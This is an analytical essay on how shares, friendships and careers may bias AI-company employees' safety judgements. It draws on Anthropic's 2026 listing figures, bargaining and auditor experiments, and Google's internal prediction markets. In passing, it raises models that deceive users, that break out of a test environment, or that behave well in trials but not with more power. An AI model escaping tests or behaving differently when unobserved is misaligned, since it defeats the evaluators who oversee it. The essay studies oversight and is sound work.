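# Financial and social incentives on employees of AI developers, and how they affect judgements of the employer's safety

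## What do employees of AI companies stand to gain or lose?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, mostly judge the safety of those models themselves. Their employees run the tests, write up the risks and advise on whether a model should be released. These employees usually own shares in the company, or will if they stay, and many have close friends among their colleagues. Economists and psychologists have long studied how such ties affect the judgement of auditors, doctors and other professionals. In AI, the concern is that they make employees too generous about their employer's safety or too quiet about its faults. Outsiders have to decide how much to discount what employees tell them.

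The public learns about a model's safety largely from a report that the company's employees write and their managers approve. Before a release, the company's safety evaluators (employees whose job includes judging whether a model is safe to train, use or release) check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users. They choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model and interpret the results, which are often ambiguous. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have tried the wrong prompts. Government institutes and independent groups also test some models, but generally for shorter periods and with whatever access the company grants.

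An evaluator who owns shares in their employer has a conflict of interest, because they are expected to judge impartially but stand to gain or lose money depending on what they conclude. The term describes the evaluator's position, not their conduct. They may still judge correctly, just as people with no money at stake can be badly wrong. An engineer who owns shares but builds billing software does not have this conflict, because nobody has asked them for an impartial judgement of the company's models.

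### Shares, and when employees can sell them

Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to receive or buy them, given as part of pay. Young technology companies rely heavily on it because it requires no cash up front. Much of it consists of stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted. An option to buy a share at $3 is worth about $80 once the share trades at $83. Companies also grant restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees whole shares at no charge.

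Employees gain ownership of promised equity on a schedule, a process called vesting. A common American schedule lasts four years, with nothing vesting in the first year and regular portions vesting after that. Employees who resign normally forfeit any unvested equity.

Shares in a private company are hard to turn into money, because there is no public market and the company can usually block a private sale. Many companies therefore hold tender offers, organised sales in which employees may sell some shares to investors. Anthropic was preparing one in early 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Nine months later the company was worth about four times as much, partly because it had raised new money. Anyone who sold at the February valuation would have missed most of the later gain,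 which is one reason staff at a fast-growing company may keep their shares even when they can sell.

A stock market listing brings a different restriction, the lock-up, which is a period when insiders may sell none or only some of their shares. Vesting and lock-ups both delay the money, but they affect different choices. Unvested equity makes it expensive to leave. Employees who resign keep vested shares that are under a lock-up, but while they can't sell, they are exposed to changes in the share price, including any caused by bad news about safety.

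### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held its initial public offering (IPO) on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its roughly 5,300 employees then held a stake worth an estimated $232 billion, or an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*). The company's registration documents support a similar figure. Employees held around 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). At $83 a share, the options were worth about $80 each and the other awards up to $83, for a total of about $235 billion. Such totals normally include awards that have not yet vested, so part of the money still depended on staying at the company.

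Few employees hold close to the average. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, estimated employees' holdings by year of hiring. *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his estimates, which assume a listing at $2 trillion. The last column below reduces them by a quarter to match a listing at $1.5 trillion.

| Year of hiring | Employees | Holding each, at $2 trillion | Holding each, at $1.5 trillion |
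|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 300 to 500 | $110m to $400m | $80m to $300m |
| 2024 | 440 to 640 | $200m to $300m | $150m to $225m |
| 2025 | about 1,360 | $70m to $95m | $50m to $70m |
| 2026 | about 3,000 | $10m to $20m | $7.5m to $15m |

More than half the staff arrived in 2026, and these estimates put their holdings at between a sixth and a third of the average. *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires* (Firoz, 2026) also reports Hill's estimates that about 5,100 employees had more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and 600 more than $100 million. Since 2,800 of 5,300 people are above $10 million, the median employee probably has only a little more than that. Both sets of numbers come from one firm's modelling, so they only weakly confirm each other.

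Benson also told CNN that joining early had mattered more for an employee's fortune than being senior. The size of a safety employee's stake may therefore bear little relation to their responsibility. A junior researcher who joined in 2023 could have ten times as much to lose as a manager who joined in 2026 and signs the risk report.

Within days a much larger total was going round. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*, put the combined wealth of the staff and co-founders at roughly $433 billion, under a headline that had staff gaining $430 billion overnight. The gap between $232 billion and $433 billion has two causes:

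- **A higher share price.** The larger figure uses the first day's closing price of $97.17, which lifts the employees' part to just over $270 billion.
- **Seven more people.** It includes the co-founders, who hold about 240 million shares each, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found from the filing. At $97.17 those shares were worth about $163 billion. The co-founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity away.

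"Overnight" is also misleading, because each co-founder's stake was already worth about $14 billion in October. By 23 November the price had fallen to around $88, and Fore gave a new total of about $350 billion for the same group. That looks too low, because scaling the $433 billion down to the new price gives about $390 billion.

Employees could turn only a small part of this into cash. Fore reported that those who were not founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 results. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the prospectus allows first-day sales of up to 315 million shares by a group that includes directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees. Further blocks of 303 million to 353 million shares are released for sale on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January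 and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow on the second full trading day after the annual results, and more after each later earnings report, over about a year. These later blocks appear to belong largely to early investors and other holders, since Fore reported that employees can next sell after the results.

### A holding of $10 million

An employee with a holding close to the median had vested shares worth $10 million at the listing price of $83, or about 120,500 shares. On the first day, the employee could sell a tenth of them, for $1 million at the listing price or about $1.2 million at the closing price. Another 35%, worth $3.5 million at the listing price, can be sold after the 2026 results, presumably in early 2027. The remaining 55%, or $5.5 million, can be sold in steps after that. An employee who sold the full tenth on the first day would still have had 90% of the original holding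 in one company's stock all winter.

The share price moved a lot in the first fortnight. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 24 November it fell to $75.61 at one point, taking the company's market value down to $999.5 billion. That price was 9% below the $83 listing price, a paper loss of about $890,000 on the employee's $10 million. Comparing the $999.5 billion with the $1.5 trillion valuation of five days earlier would wrongly suggest a loss of a third, or $3.3 million, because the two figures count different numbers of shares. The $1.5 trillion includes every share that would exist if all options and similar rights turned into stock, about 18 billion. The $999.5 billion covers only the 13 billion or so that already existed, which were worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price.

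Anthropic's shares did fall by a third, but only when measured from their first-day peak of $115. On 24 November they stood 34% below that peak, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). They then recovered, closing at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December they had closed at $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

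| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the holding, if nothing sold |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, listing price | $83.00 | $10.0m |
| 19 November, peak | $115.00 | $13.9m |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $11.7m |
| 24 November, low | $75.61 | $9.1m |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $12.8m |
| By 3 December, close | $119.68 | $14.4m |

Inquisitr found no clear cause for the drop on 24 November. When a holding can gain or lose millions in a week for reasons no employee controls, most staff will struggle to see any connection between their views on safety and their wealth. The connection is closer for the few whose advice can delay a release. If a delay would cut the share price by 5%, an evaluator with the $10 million holding would lose $500,000 by recommending it, and a colleague from the class of 2024 with $200 million would lose $10 million.

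Shares can also give employees a reason for caution, because a serious accident might cost them far more than a delay. But someone who can sell next month may profit from a successful release and sell before any harm comes to light, while someone under a long lock-up is exposed to both the gains and the losses. An employee who has already sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign, or to risk their job by annoying the management, whereas a colleague with a mortgage and unvested options cannot.

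### Other companies

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was still private when Anthropic listed. Smith, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts OpenAI's target valuation for a listing at $1.25 trillion. It is hard to estimate individual employees' stakes from that figure, because a private company need not publish how many options its staff hold, and there is no public total to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's staff also have no open market for their shares, so they can sell only when the company arranges or permits it.

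Google DeepMind and Meta pay staff partly in shares that already trade on a stock exchange. DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Employees can generally sell their shares once they vest, except around financial results, when companies restrict trading by insiders. An employee who sells each portion as it vests has little to gain or lose from later changes in the price of those shares, though the next portion is still a reason to stay. Alphabet and Meta are also very large businesses that mainly sell advertising. A safety finding that delayed one AI model would probably move Alphabet's share price much less than a similar delay would move Anthropic's, since Anthropic sells little except AI.

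xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, so its fortunes mix with those of rockets and satellite internet. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion. By Firoz's account the listing produced around 4,400 millionaires in a workforce of 22,000, or one employee in five, against 96% at Anthropic. Neither a higher valuation nor a public market guarantees that the money lasts. At Cerebras, a maker of AI chips that listed about six months before Anthropic, employees who held on to their shares saw them fall sharply, as The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* recounts.

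### Stakes other than money

For many employees, friendships matter most. Smith, who lives among AI workers in the San Francisco area, writes that almost every smart person in that circle works at Anthropic or has strongly considered it. Someone in such a circle who publicly attacks the company is also attacking their friends' work. Immigration status can matter even more. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for specialist staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Careers are also at risk, because only a handful of companies train the largest models and their managers know one another. The reputation of an evaluator who has signed several favourable reports depends on those reports being right. Many employees joined because they thought a careful company at the front of the field was better than a careless one,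 so concluding that their own employer is careless would mean admitting that they chose badly. Anthropic tries to recruit people with conviction. It asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). People who answer that well may care less about money and more about the company being in the right. But conviction can also lead people to speak up, because someone who joined to make AI safe may find it harder to stay silent about a danger than to lose their job.

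### Belief, speech and selection

Any of these stakes could make a company's workforce look more confident about safety than the evidence warrants, by changing what employees believe, what they say, or who works there.

Incentives usually change employees' beliefs through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, usually without noticing, so that it favours the conclusion one wants. An evaluator may order a second test after an alarming result but accept a reassuring result at once. The evaluator is not lying, and would give the same opinion to a spouse or in an anonymous survey.

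Employees who think their company's precautions are inadequate may keep quiet because they fear losing their shares, jobs or friendships. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they would not promise silence, which discouraged them from speaking without giving them any reason to think the company was safer.

A selection effect is a difference in a group's views that comes from who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. People who consider AI development reckless seldom apply to AI companies, and employees who lose confidence in it may resign. Benson thought that Anthropic's rising value had discouraged departures, which would keep some doubters at the company. Once employees can sell their shares, the same wealth makes it easy to leave. Palazzolo raised that prospect in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus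 of Anthropic Employees?*, on the day of the listing.

These incentives can affect critics too. A former employee may have joined a rival, built a public reputation on warnings about AI, or made friends who expect such warnings. People who left in anger are also unrepresentative of employees, and may judge the company more harshly than colleagues who saw the same things and stayed.

When researchers interpret employees' opinions of their employer's safety, it matters whether critics have changed their minds, kept quiet or resigned. Suppose that a company has 100 evaluators, 30 of whom would judge its precautions inadequate if they had nothing at stake. If owning shares leads ten of the 30 to think better of the precautions, 20 will criticise the company when asked. If ten keep quiet instead, the number is also 20. If ten resign, it is 20 out of 90, or 22%. An outsider who saw only the answers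 given openly could hardly distinguish these cases. A survey that employees trusted to be anonymous would reveal the ten who kept quiet but miss the ten who resigned, whom researchers would have to find and ask. Neither method would identify the ten who changed their minds, because they would sincerely say that the precautions were adequate. To detect that kind of bias, researchers have to compare employees' judgements with what later happened, or run experiments that give some people a stake and others none.

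## Does a personal stake change what people believe?

An estate agent who tells a buyer that a house is worth $500,000 may privately think it is worth $450,000. To find out whether a stake changes what people believe, and not just what they say, researchers usually ask for a second, private answer and pay people if it is accurate. Nobody gains by distorting that answer, so people who still favour their own side probably believe what they say. Researchers also assign people to sides at random, because otherwise a difference between the two groups might only reflect who had chosen which side.

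### Taking a side

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested this with a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from the driver of a car. The researchers paired volunteers as plaintiff and defendant, gave both the same 27 pages of case material and let them try to settle. Each $10,000 of the settlement was worth $1 in cash, and delay cost both sides money. Before bargaining, each person privately predicted what a judge who had seen the same material had awarded, and earned an extra $1 for coming within $5,000.

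Among pairs who learned their sides before reading the case, people on the motorcyclist's side predicted an award about $18,600 higher, on average, than people on the driver's side. The average gap was about $6,900 among pairs who learned their sides after reading. Of the pairs who knew their sides while reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

Both groups had the same money at stake, so hoping to win should have biased them equally. Most of the bias must have arisen while people were reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, in which each side gives more weight to the facts that help it. Someone who has already read the file with an open mind has less left to reinterpret. In a follow-up, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) had litigants list the weaknesses of their own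 case before negotiating, which brought the two sides' predictions closer together.

Employees of AI companies are nearly always in the same position as the people who learned their side first, because they accept the job and the equity before they see the internal test results. The same is true of a campaigner who takes a job at an organisation critical of AI companies and then reads those companies' safety reports.

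A commission can have a similar effect. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a less informed client, and offered them a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers who learned about the commission before comparing the investments were more likely to recommend the one that paid it than advisers who learned afterwards. Advisers who cared only about money would have recommended it regardless of when they learned. The early group could persuade themselves that the investment that paid them was also the better one, while the late group had already formed an opinion and would have had to go against it knowingly.

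Taking the money away may not undo the effect. Researchers who ran another adviser experiment reported on an LSE blog that some advisers whose recommendations had been biased by a bonus stuck to them after the bonus ended. Changing their advice would have meant admitting to themselves that the money had swayed them. An employee who sells all their shares may likewise keep the opinions they formed while they owned them.

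### Valuing a company for a client

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of the public, but the company hires and pays them. Their position closely parallels that of safety evaluators inside AI companies. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each judged five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

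The difference is modest, but the conditions made any difference hard to produce. The employer was imaginary, the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the participants had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction. More experienced auditors were no less affected. However, nobody paid the participants for accuracy, so some may have been acting out a role rather than reporting what they believed.

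The second experiment dealt with that problem. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people around two universities in Pittsburgh and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same material about a company. The buyer and seller valued it, the agents commented on those valuations, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price. Each agent also gave the researchers a private valuation that was meant to be impartial. Agents earned $3 if this was within $3 million of the $14 million valuation made by a panel of eight professors of accounting and finance.

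The sellers' agents gave an average private valuation of $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents greatly underestimated how much their role had biased them. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their figure was $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

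How the agents were paid made no clear difference to their private valuations. Some received a flat $9, others earned $3 plus 50 cents for every million dollars the price moved in their client's favour, and a third group earned $3 plus up to $10 that the client could award afterwards. Even agents on the flat fee gave private valuations that favoured their client. Moore and colleagues suggest that someone paid to argue for a high price can use the money as an excuse and keep their real opinion, whereas someone who argues out of loyalty has no such excuse and finds it more comfortable to decide that the high price is right.

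If that is correct, an AI employee's loyalty to colleagues could bias their beliefs more than their shares do. But the experiment was too small to establish that money doesn't matter. Its 56 agents were split among three pay schemes and two sides, so each group had only nine or ten people. Individual valuations typically differed by $5 million or more, so a large effect of pay could easily have gone unnoticed. The third experiment, which paid every agent a flat $9, did not find that closer relationships increased bias. Agents who had chatted with their clients about hobbies and home towns were not clearly more biased than those who had only exchanged paperwork with them. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest ($1.4 million against $3.5 million), but this could have been chance.

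Some of the bias may have come from the task itself rather than from any motive. The agents had seen their client's figure and commented on it before they gave their private valuations. Arguments that people have just made come to mind more easily than arguments against them, and a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimates towards it, usually without their noticing. An evaluator who has spent a month drafting a reassuring report could be affected in the same way without owning any shares in the company. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), an earlier theoretical paper, uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realising it.

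### When wishful thinking fails to appear

A personal stake doesn't always change what people believe. Researchers who have looked for wishful thinking in its simplest form have often failed to find it. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed people a grid of squares or a jar of beads in two colours and asked how likely a random draw was to produce one of the colours. In four experiments, people gave no higher probability when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

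Two of the same researchers later found an effect that looked like wishful thinking but may have had another cause. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next match. They rated that team's chances higher than people who were promised money if its opponent won. But when the researchers drew attention to one team without offering money, people rated that team's chances higher too. The promise of money may have raised people's estimates only by drawing their attention to the team. Employees of AI developers spend much of their working day thinking about their own company's models, so attention could also explain some of their confidence.

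The clearest evidence for wishful thinking comes from experiments in which people face a possible bad outcome. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five such experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of those directions, they had a one-in-three chance of getting a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Their answers had no effect on the shock, and a correct answer could earn money, so it was in their interest to report what they saw. In the later experiments, the threat was losing money.

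People were worse at recognising a pattern when it meant they might be hurt. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the paper, gives detailed results for the first four experiments. Across those experiments, participants were right 78.0% of the time when the pattern was harmless and 69.7% of the time when it was threatening. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the threat reduced their advantage over chance by almost a third.

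| Task | Threat | Participants | Fall in accuracy when the pattern was threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted pattern, in a laboratory | Electric shock | 60 | 4 percentage points |
| One tilted pattern, online | Loss of 10p or £5 | 221 | 17 points |
| Eight tilted patterns in a row | Loss of £1 | 426 | 4 points |
| Judging which of two colours has more dots | Loss of £1 | 407 | 8.5 points |

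The threat might simply have distracted people, so the researchers added rounds with no threat to the second experiment. Accuracy in those rounds was 71.2%, compared with 60.3% for threatening patterns and 77.0% for harmless ones. Distraction would not explain why people identified harmless patterns more accurately than patterns in the no-threat rounds, but an inclination to see harmless patterns would. Similarly, if an AI company's precautions are adequate, optimistic employees will judge them more accurately than neutral ones would, and their mistakes will come when the precautions are inadequate.

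The explanation from the football study does not fit well here either. The researchers kept reminding people which pattern was dangerous, so attention alone should have made people report that pattern more often, but they reported it less often.

### What makes the difference

The clarity of the evidence explains much of the disagreement. Bar-Hillel and Budescu's participants could see the squares or beads in front of them, so it was hard to make a mistake in their own favour. The lawsuit and the company valuation involved pages of conflicting facts and had no obvious right answer. In each experiment, Engelmann and colleagues varied the difficulty and found more wishful thinking when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the shock experiment, the effect was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and too small to distinguish from chance for the easier ones.

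Safety evaluations produce both clear and ambiguous evidence. If a model breaks out of its test environment, even an evaluator with $50 million in shares would struggle to dismiss that. If it fails a biology task after three days of prompting, an evaluator can honestly argue either that it lacks the ability or that the prompts were poor. Owning shares should therefore most affect the judgement that a model is probably not dangerous.

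Losses may also matter more than gains. In their fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues presented the same kind of outcome as either a loss or a gain. They found wishful thinking only about losses, and some pessimism about gains. That could explain why earlier studies, which were mostly about winning money, had mixed results. It doesn't explain Bar-Hillel and Budescu's results, because some of their draws involved a loss. An employee who already counts their shares as wealth will see a fall in price as a loss. Even an evaluator who owns no shares, if frightened of dangerous models, has a reason to hope that the one they are testing is safe.

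Paying people more to be accurate helped less than economists might expect. Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people trade the comfort of a false belief against its cost. The amount of wishful thinking, W, is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how bad the feared outcome would be, q is the chance that it happens if the threatening pattern has appeared, and σ is how strongly the person feels dread. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of believing something the evidence doesn't support, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. According to the formula, people should deceive themselves more when they have more to lose, and less when accuracy pays better or the evidence is clearer.

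Only the prediction about clarity held up well. In the second experiment, the researchers raised the prize for a correct answer from 10p to £8, and wishful thinking went from 16.6 points to 17.0. People concentrated harder and took longer, so they had noticed the money. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made them more anxious but added only 2.7 points of wishful thinking, which could have been chance. In the researchers' revised explanation, people distort ambiguous evidence almost automatically, up to a limit set by how ambiguous it is, without weighing the downsides.

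Higher pay did reduce wishful thinking when people could find the answer through effort. In the dot experiment, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. About 38% said they counted sometimes. When the prize went up, this group took longer, got more answers right and showed less wishful thinking. The 53% who never counted did not improve. Valuing a company is more like judging the quick pattern than counting the dots, because studying the file for longer won't reveal the answer. That may be why the agents' $3 had so little effect.

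An AI company that wants unbiased evaluations would therefore gain more by giving evaluators the time and access to run decisive tests than by rewarding them for being right. But many of the most important questions can't be settled by counting. For example, no available test can establish whether a model that behaves well in every trial would also behave well if it had far more power.

People also differ in how prone they are to wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues measured it for each person in two halves of the trials and found correlations of around 0.5 between them, so it was a fairly stable trait. Most people showed some of it, but others leaned towards the threatening answer. Two evaluators with identical shareholdings may therefore be biased by very different amounts, and one of them may judge the employer to be less safe than it is.

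### From the laboratory to an AI company

Nobody in these experiments stood to lose more than about £25, while a typical Anthropic employee's holding can rise or fall by millions of dollars in a week. Larger stakes probably increase the bias, though perhaps not in proportion. In the pattern experiment, raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 had no clear effect, so an evaluator with $200 million may not be twenty times as biased as one with $10 million. But no experiment has come near such sums, and results from such small stakes are a poor guide to them. An evaluator's mistake can also have far worse consequences than a lost $3 bonus, including damage to their reputation and, in the worst case, many deaths. That should reduce the bias wherever more work would produce a clearer answer.

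Most employees may be biased even though nothing they conclude will move the share price. In the experiments, the people who feared a shock were biased despite knowing that their answers couldn't prevent it, and so were the agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing if their client did well.

The tasks were also short, an hour or so at most in the laboratory. Real evaluators have weeks and can repeat a test or ask a colleague, which should make them less biased than someone who glimpses a pattern for a fraction of a second. But they also choose which tests to run and when to stop, whereas the experimenters gave everyone on both sides the same evidence. Evaluators who retest only the alarming results will have biased evidence, however fairly they interpret it. I expect this freedom to add more bias than the extra time removes when the questions are vague, and less when a decisive test exists.

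Practice alone is unlikely to correct wishful thinking. In two of the three experiments with monetary losses, it showed no clear change over dozens of trials, and in the third it increased.

Finally, the participants had no career at stake. They had been on their side for only a few minutes and would never see their client or opponent again. An employee of an AI developer chose the company, may have moved across the world to join it, and sees the same colleagues every day. These differences probably make the bias stronger. Professional training and colleagues who check the work reduce it, but the auditors' answers suggest that training isn't enough. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also found motivated bias among practising doctors and financial planners when they judged conflict-of-interest rules that would affect their own profession.

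Evidence from people with real careers at stake is rarer and harder to interpret. Babcock and Loewenstein also studied pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and found a similar bias in what each side considered fair. Both sides were arguing over real salaries and budgets, and many of the people involved would have to work together afterwards. But they had not been randomly assigned to sides, and some may have given answers that would help them in the next negotiation.

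## How accurate are employees about their own company?

In April 2005, Google began letting its employees bet on whether the company would meet its goals. These employees had shares, careers and friends at Google, and economists could use the bets to compare their beliefs about the company with what happened. The bets covered deadlines, user numbers and product quality, and none of the published results are about safety.

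### Betting on Google's goals

Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed the first two and a half years of betting on Google's internal prediction markets, which Cowgill had helped to create as an employee. Each quarter the organisers posted 25 to 30 questions, such as how many people would use Gmail by the end of the quarter, with two to five possible answers. Employees started the quarter with equal amounts of an artificial currency, the Gooble, and used it to trade securities tied to the answers. A security paid one Gooble if its answer was right and nothing otherwise.

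The price of a security can therefore be read as a probability. If the security for "the product will launch on time" trades at 0.46, traders as a group think the chance of that is about 46%. An employee who thinks the chance is 30% can expect to profit by selling at 0.46, which pushes the price down.

At the end of the quarter, Google converted Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. The raffle made every extra Gooble equally valuable, whereas one big prize for the best trader would have encouraged bets on long shots.

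Employees could have used their bets to please managers. According to IT Business' *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*, Cowgill told a conference that this was unlikely because traders didn't know who was on the other side of a bet. But prices appeared on the home page of Google's internal website, so a team could still have bet on its own project to make it look healthy. Traders were at least willing to embarrass senior management. When Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a particular executive, they gave it little chance of succeeding in the next quarter, and a senior manager joked at a company meeting that he was outraged by "the lack of brown-nosing".

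Only about 5% of Google's permanent employees and interns ever traded. Those who did were more likely than their colleagues to be programmers and to subscribe to email lists about investing or poker, so they were probably also more comfortable with probabilities.

### Prices compared with results

Traders were too optimistic about Google, mainly on questions with two possible answers. The table compares average prices with outcomes for questions where one answer was clearly better for the company, giving more weight to questions on which employees traded more.

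| Type of question | Answer | Average price | How often it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Better for Google | 46% | 20% |
| Two answers | Worse for Google | 56% | 79% |
| Five answers | Best for Google | 24% | 27% |
| Five answers | Middle | 30% | 18% |
| Five answers | Worst for Google | 16% | 24% |

On questions with two possible outcomes, an employee who bought 100 securities on the better outcome at the average price would have paid 45.6 Goobles and got back 19.9, a loss of 56%. Buying 100 on the worse outcome would have cost 56.3 Goobles and returned 79, a gain of 40%. On questions with five possible outcomes, employees' main mistake was to expect middling results too often.

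Across all these questions, Cowgill and colleagues estimated that traders overpriced good outcomes by about 10 percentage points. The same week, Cowgill (2008) wrote in *The flow of information at the Googleplex*, a post on Google's official blog, that good outcomes were overpriced by 20%. The post doesn't explain this figure, which may be 10 points as a share of a price of about 50, or the gap between the best outcome, overpriced by 10 points, and the worst, underpriced by about the same amount. Two of the same economists, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), again put the overpricing at about 10 points in a later draft, *Corporate Prediction Markets*.

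Bad luck probably doesn't explain the optimism, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period. The optimism also varied widely by subject. In the 2013 draft, traders overpriced good outcomes by 24 points on whether projects would finish on schedule, 9 points on product quality, and 4 points on how many users a product would attract. The last two figures could have been due to chance, and the one for quality came from only 22 questions. Traders were too pessimistic about outside news that affected Google.

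Employees were most optimistic about things they controlled. This fits concern for their own team's reputation better than general optimism about the company. It also fits the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, which affects even people who own no shares. Google advised teams to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, and traders may also have started from those goals without lowering them enough.

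Evaluating safety partly means judging colleagues' work, as does forecasting whether they will finish a project. But it also means predicting how people outside the company will use a product, and traders in Google's internal prediction markets were nearly unbiased when forecasting how many people would use one.

### New employees, project teams and neighbours

New employees at Google made more optimistic bets than longer-serving ones. Most had come straight from university and may not yet have learned that Google's deadlines were goals rather than forecasts. If this optimism fades with experience, a company's average optimism will depend on how fast it is hiring. More than half of Anthropic's staff at the time of its listing had joined that year, though many had presumably worked elsewhere first.

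It is less clear whether people were optimistic about their own projects. In the 2013 draft, members of a project's team bet somewhat more optimistically on it than other traders did, but the difference could have been due to chance. Their friends' bets were more clearly optimistic. Together the two groups made about 10% of trades and earned no more than anyone else, so any inside knowledge didn't help them. Experienced software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and earned better returns. They understood the technology, but most had no stake in the project they were betting on.

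Where employees sat had the strongest influence on how they traded. Cowgill and colleagues had the coordinates of employees' desks at four American offices. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, an employee was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. The similarity weakened with distance across a floor, and employees on different floors of a building traded no more alike than employees in different cities. Friendship made no clear difference after controlling for desk distance.

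Google's staff moved desks about every 90 days, which let Cowgill and colleagues check whether neighbours traded alike only because Google had seated like-minded people together. Employees traded like their current neighbours and like those they had sat beside three months earlier, but not like people who would become their neighbours three months later. So they were probably picking up opinions from whoever sat nearby. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of the questions were peripheral to people's jobs and the kind of thing that comes up in idle conversation. Opinions about an evaluator's main work may spread through other channels. Still, if five evaluators who sit together all think a model is safe, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who have never discussed it.

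### Employees against experts

Optimistic employees can still be the best forecasters available. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) reports that prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries were more accurate than each company's own experts. The published version calls Koch "Firm X", but the 2013 draft names it.

The economists measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, which penalises large mistakes most.

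| Company | What employees forecast | Compared with | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly sales of six vehicle lines | Official sales forecasts | 26% |
| Google | Demand for its products | Ranges set by product managers and other experts | 27% |
| Koch | Economic statistics, in ranges | Ranges set by experts | 8% |
| Koch | Economic statistics, above or below a threshold | Thresholds set by experts | 9% |

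Ford's comparison is the most demanding, because the company plans production around its official forecasts and prepares them carefully. At Google and Koch, the experts were only asked to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges or to pick a midpoint, and they may not have tried very hard. But Ford's result is also the least certain. It rests on 78 forecasts over 13 weeks, and a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten if the market were no more accurate than the experts.

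The Google comparison covers only demand for products, about which employees had shown little optimism. Employees were most optimistic about project deadlines, but there were no expert forecasts of those. So the result doesn't establish that biased employees outperform unbiased experts.

Ford also asked employees to bet on whether focus groups would like new features, including a vacuum cleaner built into the car. Traders overestimated the appeal of most of them. In the 48 markets the economists analysed, features that divided employees never seemed to win enough support from the public. Traders had to buy to bet on a feature, so a preference for buying over selling could explain part of this result. The markets ran for only about two weeks, which was too short to tell whether traders would have improved.

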